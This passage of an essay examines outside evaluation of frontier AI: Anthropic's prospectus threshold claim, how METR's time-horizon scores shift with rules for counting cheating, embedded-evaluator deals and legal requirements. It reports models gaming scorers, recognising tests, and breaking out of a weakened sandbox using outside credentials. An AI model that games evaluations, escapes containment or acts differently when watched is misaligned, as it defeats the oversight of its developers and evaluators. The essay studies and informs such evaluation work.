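| 10 November | Amended prospectus | None | Met, on expected progress |

These figures come from different methods and sets of models, so the small differences between them mean little. They also don't explain why Anthropic made its decision on 10 November and not a week earlier. METR's report or new internal forecasts may have prompted the decision, or Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted to protect the prospectus from a claim that it had hidden a risk. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

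Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for two years of clear data will adopt its safeguards two years late. A rating based on expectations can avoid this delay, but nobody outside the company can check a forecast whose basis is secret, and the company can revise it without any change in its models.

A share prospectus was also an odd place to announce the decision. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed only the company's safety publications would have read on Monday that the model had not met the threshold, and might have missed Tuesday's filing.

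Anthropic also had a financial interest in how investors read the filing. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the same amendment offered shares worth up to $64.4 billion. Investors may see AI that speeds up its own development as a serious risk or as a strong reason to buy.

Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are trustworthy. Its commitment to delay applies only if no competitor is close behind.

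### How a scoring rule moves a result

METR's best-known measure, a model's *time horizon*, can depend heavily on a rule that most readers never see. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

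Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves 8 as intended, cheats on 6 and fails 6.

| How the scorer counts cheating | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Leaves those attempts out | 8 of 14 | 57% |
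| As success | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The model's time horizon is below 40 hours under the first rule and above 40 hours under the other two, although the model did the same things in each case.

The effect can be very large because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Raising the required success rate by 30 percentage points cut the time horizon to less than a tenth of its length. In the invented example, the choice of scoring rule also changes the success rate by 30 points.

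No rule for scoring cheating is right for every purpose. A customer who wants honest work should probably count cheating as failure. Someone worried about danger might not, because a model that cheated may also have been able to do the task properly. An evaluator should choose the main rule before seeing the results and publish the scores under the other rules too. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours and published only one of METR's three figures, whether the model crossed the threshold would have depended on which figure the developer chose.

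### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may make only limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

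These terms are much better than the ones METR had for its acceleration report, a separate project. It is not yet clear how much Anthropic will count as architecture details.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, which thezvi describes:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length of first stage | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer without detection | Four months, with six people | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
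| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward | Not given | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Not given | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Apollo has the clearest published terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

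That last rule is a sensible compromise because it protects OpenAI from gossip while still showing when the company won't confirm something. But employees, like the whistleblower at MORSE Corp, are often the first to know that a rating is false, and they may say less if a manager has to approve the result.

The agreements fall short of employee-level access. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it covered less than METR had proposed.

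Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had a grievance against the company, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew what such access involves. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still haggling over small improvements when Altman had already publicly promised access.

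OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. It didn't mention Altman's pledge. If later phases bring wider access, the slow start will look like ordinary caution about giving outsiders access to sensitive systems. Until then, "embedded evaluator" means different things at the two companies, so whether a report deserves extra trust depends on which kind was involved.

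METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as it discloses in *Featured Research*. It therefore wouldn't lose a fee by giving an unfavorable assessment, but it could lose the access it needs for its work. Its criticism of Anthropic's August report is some evidence that this risk hasn't stopped it from criticizing developers.

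### What the law requires

The accord includes a promise to use outside auditors, but no one can enforce it in court. California's law on frontier AI, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also requires them to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Its code of practice, published in 2025, also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, but signing the code is voluntary.

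American securities law requires an independent accountant to audit the annual accounts in a company's prospectus. In its prospectus, Anthropic also stated that it had met a threshold for AI research. The law required no equivalent audit of that statement, although it does penalise misleading statements to investors.

### What carries over from military checks

Many of the practices that make army inspections effective also apply to inspections of AI developers. METR learned more from 11 weeks inside Anthropic than it could have from published system cards, just as an army inspector learns more by visiting a motor pool than by reading a readiness report. Reporting 1.97 instead of "less than 2" would show readers how close the result is to 2, just as putting a unit's percentage beside its tier shows how close the unit is to the next tier. With a dated log of definitions and evidence, readers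 would not have had to compare three versions of a prospectus.

Models are easier to inspect than battalions in one way. An evaluator can run the same model on the same task a thousand times, or test it again next year, unchanged. A battalion changes between tests, because it learns from the first exercise and may have a new commander by the second.

But a surprise inspection is harder to arrange for a model than for airmen, because a model may recognise a test from the way it is written. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 was the recent Claude model that most often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

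The same card includes an encouraging result that is hard to interpret for this reason. Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer model may be much better behaved, or it may be better at noticing when someone is watching. Anthropic also uses internal monitoring and studies of the model's inner workings, which should help show which explanation is right.

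There are also very few models. An inspectorate with 100 battalions can draw a random sample, work out how often units over-rate themselves and compare one group with another. Anthropic's acceleration estimate rests on a modest number of related models from one company, a limitation that careful statistics can't remove. The models since October 2025 largely determine the result, and adding the newest unreleased ones raised it from 1.7 to 1.9.

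Many tests also can't show how much better the next model is, because current models already get almost everything right. METR reported that Mythos 5.2 "nearly saturates" an internal long task of which earlier models had solved half to three-quarters. Armies rarely have this problem, because an opposing force can always make an exercise harder. Evaluators can write harder tasks too, but they need many, and a task that would take a skilled person a month is slow and expensive to build.

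The most basic difference is that nobody has settled what counts as adequate performance in AI tests. The US Army's cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but a commander knows that 79 per cent of the required soldiers means level 3. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for teams using Opus 5.5, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for new biological weapons. thezvi agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the verdict.

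The research threshold does have a number, which is an improvement. An evaluator can point out that 1.97 is close to 2, and an outsider can object to a verdict of "not met" when 32% of refits reach the cut-off. But they can't yet agree on what to measure against the threshold, because the benchmark index, the amount of code, staff opinion and the share of work that Claude leads all produce different results.
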